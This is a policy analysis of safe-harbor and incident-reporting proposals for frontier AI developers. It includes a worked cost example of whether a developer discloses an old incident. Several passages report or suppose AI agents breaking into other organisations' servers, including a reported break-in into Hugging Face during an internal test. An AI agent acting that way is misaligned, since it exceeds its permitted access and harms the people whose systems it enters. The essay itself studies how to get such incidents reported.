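GovAI's September 2026 brief comes closest to a complete package. It recommends that US states and the EU require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve, require independent investigations of serious cases, and pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports. These measures depend on one another. A duty to report near misses creates more breaches that developers might hide, so they need the safe harbor as a reason to disclose. Preserved data and better ways of tracing an agent to its developer make hiding riskier. The pilots would let regulators test different safe harbor terms before legislators commit to any.

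The safe harbors proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* would mainly protect people other than AI developers. The paper defines the term broadly, but it recommends that policymakers create safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established best practices, and the protection should not create a "liability gap". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, likewise recommend safe harbors for third-party evaluators, along with clear protection for whistleblowers. Neither proposal directly benefits a developer that reports its own failures. But evaluators who don't fear a lawsuit will probably find more failures, which makes it riskier for developers not to report them.

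Bommasani and colleagues also recommend a system for reporting harm that AI causes after release. They wrote a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a system limited to released models would not have covered most of that incident.

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, designed a mandatory reporting system that builds on its earlier proposal for three reporting channels (CSET, 2025). Companies would have to report certain incidents and could choose to report others, and members of the public could also report incidents. CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. The design relies more on legal duties, outside reports and investigators than on leniency.

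*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that firms that fear lawsuits tend to hide forensic findings, so other firms can't learn from them. The paper recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, an anonymized database for voluntary reports at the standards agency NIST, and a change in how insurers pay claims, under which an insurer could require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

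That condition would work without any regulator, since a developer that wants the money has to produce the account. But a plaintiff could then ask a court for the account, so the condition may add to the original problem unless the law also protects it. The paper's most encouraging precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and used them to develop best practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. Those claims were already closed, so sharing the details could do the doctors little further legal harm. AI developers would have to wait years before they could discuss their incidents as safely.

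Herbosch suggests two versions of protection for the EU. Under the stronger one, a developer that reports would be protected from sanctions, as in aviation. Under the softer one, the AI Office would issue guidance saying that it presumes good faith when a developer reports every incident, and that it will mostly monitor such developers instead of penalizing them. A developer that reported only its newest incident would not qualify, so this is the only proposal that gives developers a reason to report old ones. But a developer couldn't tell from the guidance how much it would have to pay for those older incidents.

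The US government has moved furthest toward adopting such protections. Two months after the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure, the administration issued a memo that gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber incidents and propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report. The memo covers threats to companies, so it is unclear whether it would help a developer whose own agent was the attacker.

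| Proposal | What developers would report | Protection | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Near misses and internal incidents as well as serious harm | Pilot safe harbors for early, candid reports | State and EU authorities |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Safety practices across the whole company, opened to auditors | Safe harbor for good-faith auditing and research | Auditors, and regulators in some cases |
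| Bommasani and colleagues | Harm after release | Safe harbor for outside evaluators | A government reporting system |
| CSET | Some incidents by law, others voluntarily | Mainly duties and investigation instead | A government system with an independent investigator |
| *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | Severe incidents by law, others voluntarily | Anonymity for voluntary reports | NIST, for the voluntary reports |
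| Herbosch | Serious incidents under the AI Act | Full safe harbor, or lighter enforcement for those that report everything | The AI Office |
| US memo of December 2026 | Cyber incidents that no law requires them to report | Reduced liability, on terms that agencies propose | Federal agencies |

### The choices a safe harbor involves

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries by seven features, including who sends and receives reports, whether near misses count, and whether reporters stay anonymous. The age of the incident is not one of the seven, but it probably should be for AI developers, because a regulator has to decide whether a report settles only the incident it describes or older breaches too.

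Protecting developers only for new incidents is simpler, and it avoids forgiving past conduct, which can no longer be deterred. But follow-up questions about a first report tend to uncover earlier failures, so a developer with a long history gets little from protection for only the newest one. A regulator could also cover older incidents of the same kind, as Medicare does when it asks a provider to look for other overpayments with the same cause.

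Deadlines raise a similar conflict, because regulators want to hear quickly and a developer wants to know what happened before it commits itself. Where fast reporting would interfere with stopping the harm, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report afterwards. Under SAFE, a draft standard for incidents involving AI agents that circulated in August 2026, a company would tell the affected organization immediately, file a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days, and give an account of the repairs within 90. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out that the draft has no legal safe harbor. A company that follows it would produce a dated record of its failure at every stage without gaining any protection.

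Protection is also worth less if many other authorities see the report. Arnold and Llerena want states to share reports with federal officials and US allies, and they note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the EU exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements. Sharing would help governments respond to a dangerous model, but a developer reporting in Brussels would have to consider what an American agency might do with the report. Governments could address this by sharing reports on the condition that the receiving agency may use them to warn others but not to start a case. Congress already did this for mandatory reports of attacks on critical infrastructure. An older law that protects companies when they share cyber threat data is due to expire on December 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

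Developers could report to a body other than an enforcement agency, such as NIST, which has no power to fine anyone. A House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would send reports to the Secretary of Commerce. The recipient could also be private. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the frontier developers it insures, that would review their incidents. Each developer would help pay for the others' failures and so have reason to examine them closely. But rivals would also learn about one another's weaknesses, and they might agree to review each other's incidents leniently.

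Exclusions are the hardest part to draft. Most writers agree that bad faith should disqualify a company, but two common exclusions could easily exclude too many developers. If a regulator excludes "repeated" failures and counts incidents, a developer that reports two similar ones at once would lose protection for being thorough. EPA avoids this by counting only violations that someone had already pointed out to the company. An exclusion for "concealed" failures could likewise shut out every developer that missed a deadline, since each of them kept quiet for a while. This exclusion would be better limited to active steps such as deleting logs or giving a regulator a false answer.

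### An October 2025 incident that comes to light in December 2026

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU's code of practice is investigating a new break-in by one of its agents. Its lawyers find an old security ticket showing that another agent broke into a small company's server in October 2025. The engineers who dealt with it closed the hole and told nobody outside the developer. The agent ran on a model released that September, so the reporting duty already applied. The code's five-day deadline started when the engineers learned of the break-in, so it passed more than a year ago.

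Using the earlier figures, the developer's fine is 100 for not reporting the new incident and 30 for not having reported the old one. If it reports neither, the Commission has a 40 percent chance of discovering both. If it reports the new one on time, it expects to pay 20 for other failings that the report reveals, and the investigation has an 80 percent chance of uncovering the old incident.

| Rules | Report neither | Report only the new incident | Report both |
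|---|---|---|---|
| Present EU rules | 52 | 44 | 50 |
| Safe harbor for the new incident only | 52 | 24 | 30 |
| Safe harbor that also covers older incidents reported within 90 days | 52 | 24 | 0 |

Under the present rules, the developer's cheapest choice is to report the new incident and leave out the old one. A safe harbor for the new incident makes reporting it much cheaper, but reporting the old one as well still costs 6 more than hiding it. Only the third set of rules gives the developer a reason to report the old incident, from October 2025.

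It is unclear whether the Commission can fine breaches from the year before its enforcement powers began, but this doesn't change the developer's choice. If a court is 50% likely to reject the fine, admitting the old incident costs 15 and hiding it costs 12, so the developer still hides it.

It makes more difference if the Commission asks the developer to list its earlier incidents, because leaving one out is then a new breach. Suppose that breach adds 30 to the fine if it is discovered. Under the present rules, reporting only the new incident then costs 68, and reporting both costs the least, though only 2 less than reporting neither. With a safe harbor for the new incident, reporting both costs 30, compared with 48 for reporting only the new one and 52 for reporting neither. So a regulator that always asks about past incidents might not need to forgive them, at least when the developer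 has only one old incident and faces no lawsuits.

In the third version, the 90 days start when the developer reports the new incident. That gives the developer time to search its logs, but it could also withhold old failures until a new one forced it to come forward, knowing it would then have 90 days to report the rest. The regulator could prevent this by limiting the safe harbor to incidents that happened before it began. A single closing date for everyone, such as the end of 2027, would also prevent it, though companies that expected a second amnesty might wait for that.

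### Objections and replies

Critics could object that the third version rewards negligence, because a developer pays nothing for two break-ins and a report that was 14 months late. Guerrero and Innes's research linked sweeping immunity to more pollution, which supports this worry. But a full waiver isn't necessary to encourage reporting. If the regulator charged 20 for the new incident and 15 for the old one, reporting both would cost 35, still less than hiding the old incident (44) or keeping silent (52).

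IAPS suggests a way to encourage reporting that doesn't depend on waiving fines. Developers would make an upfront payment when they joined a reporting framework and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Suppose the framework still holds 60 of a developer's money, which the developer loses if a hidden incident comes to light. In the example, hiding the October 2025 incident would then cost 72 (80 percent of 90), compared with 30 for admitting it. Getting developers to join would be difficult, because IAPS envisions voluntary commitments and a company with a lot to hide would be foolish to pay.

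A safe harbor could also hurt the people an AI system has harmed. If it covers only the regulator's fines, victims can still sue, and they may be better off. The small company in the example doesn't know whose agent broke into its server, so it can't sue anyone until somebody tells it. Under a safe harbor that blocked private lawsuits, the company would learn who was responsible but lose its claim. Yet without some limit on lawsuits, waiving fines may not persuade the developer to report. If lawsuits and lost business over the two incidents would cost it more than about 87, reporting both costs more than staying silent, even when the regulator waives all its fines.

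*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses ordinary lawsuits, immunity for companies that accept audits and disclosure, and no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Legislators could combine the last two, so that a developer that reports is protected from lawsuits and a fund pays its victims. If a developer's contributions rose with each incident it reported, the fund would discourage reporting. Flat contributions would avoid this but would not penalize careless developers. A levy based on how much a developer uses its agents might be a tolerable compromise.

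Some critics would worry less about the developers than about the regulator, which may stop asking hard questions if it depends on a dozen companies for its information and has promised not to penalize them. This happened at the FAA in the Southwest case. The agency and Congress then kept the waiver but added checks on the officials who accept disclosures. For AI, the independent investigations that GovAI and CSET recommend would serve the same purpose as those checks, if investigators could open cases without the agency's permission.

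Developers might also flood the regulator with trivial reports, either to look cooperative or to bury a serious one. EPA's experience suggests this is likely, since most of the violations companies disclose to it are paperwork failures. The volume should be manageable. Twelve developers each reporting 100 near misses a month would file 1,200 reports, less than an eighth of what NASA receives from aviation. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine reports, which would suit minor cases. Noticing the one report that matters would be harder, so a regulator might ask each developer to name the incident that worried it most. A developer that had buried a break-in among paperwork errors would then have to give a false answer to keep it hidden.

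The last objection, that a safe harbor achieves little without real inspection, seems the most serious. If the chance of discovery in the example fell from 40 to 10 percent, silence would cost only 13. A safe harbor for the new incident alone would no longer be enough, because reporting would cost at least 24. Even a full waiver for both would fail if lawsuits and lost business exceeded about 14, down from a threshold of 87 before.

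The US memo is weak on this point because it eases liability without adding inspections. California may do better. An executive order directs state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, and the Institute for Law & AI, which has republished Herbosch's article, has submitted its own recommendations. Its proposals would let the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with the help of outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so they couldn't avoid the duty to report by not looking. The institute doesn't propose a safe harbor, but a state that adopted these powers could offer one later, when developers had more reason to want it.
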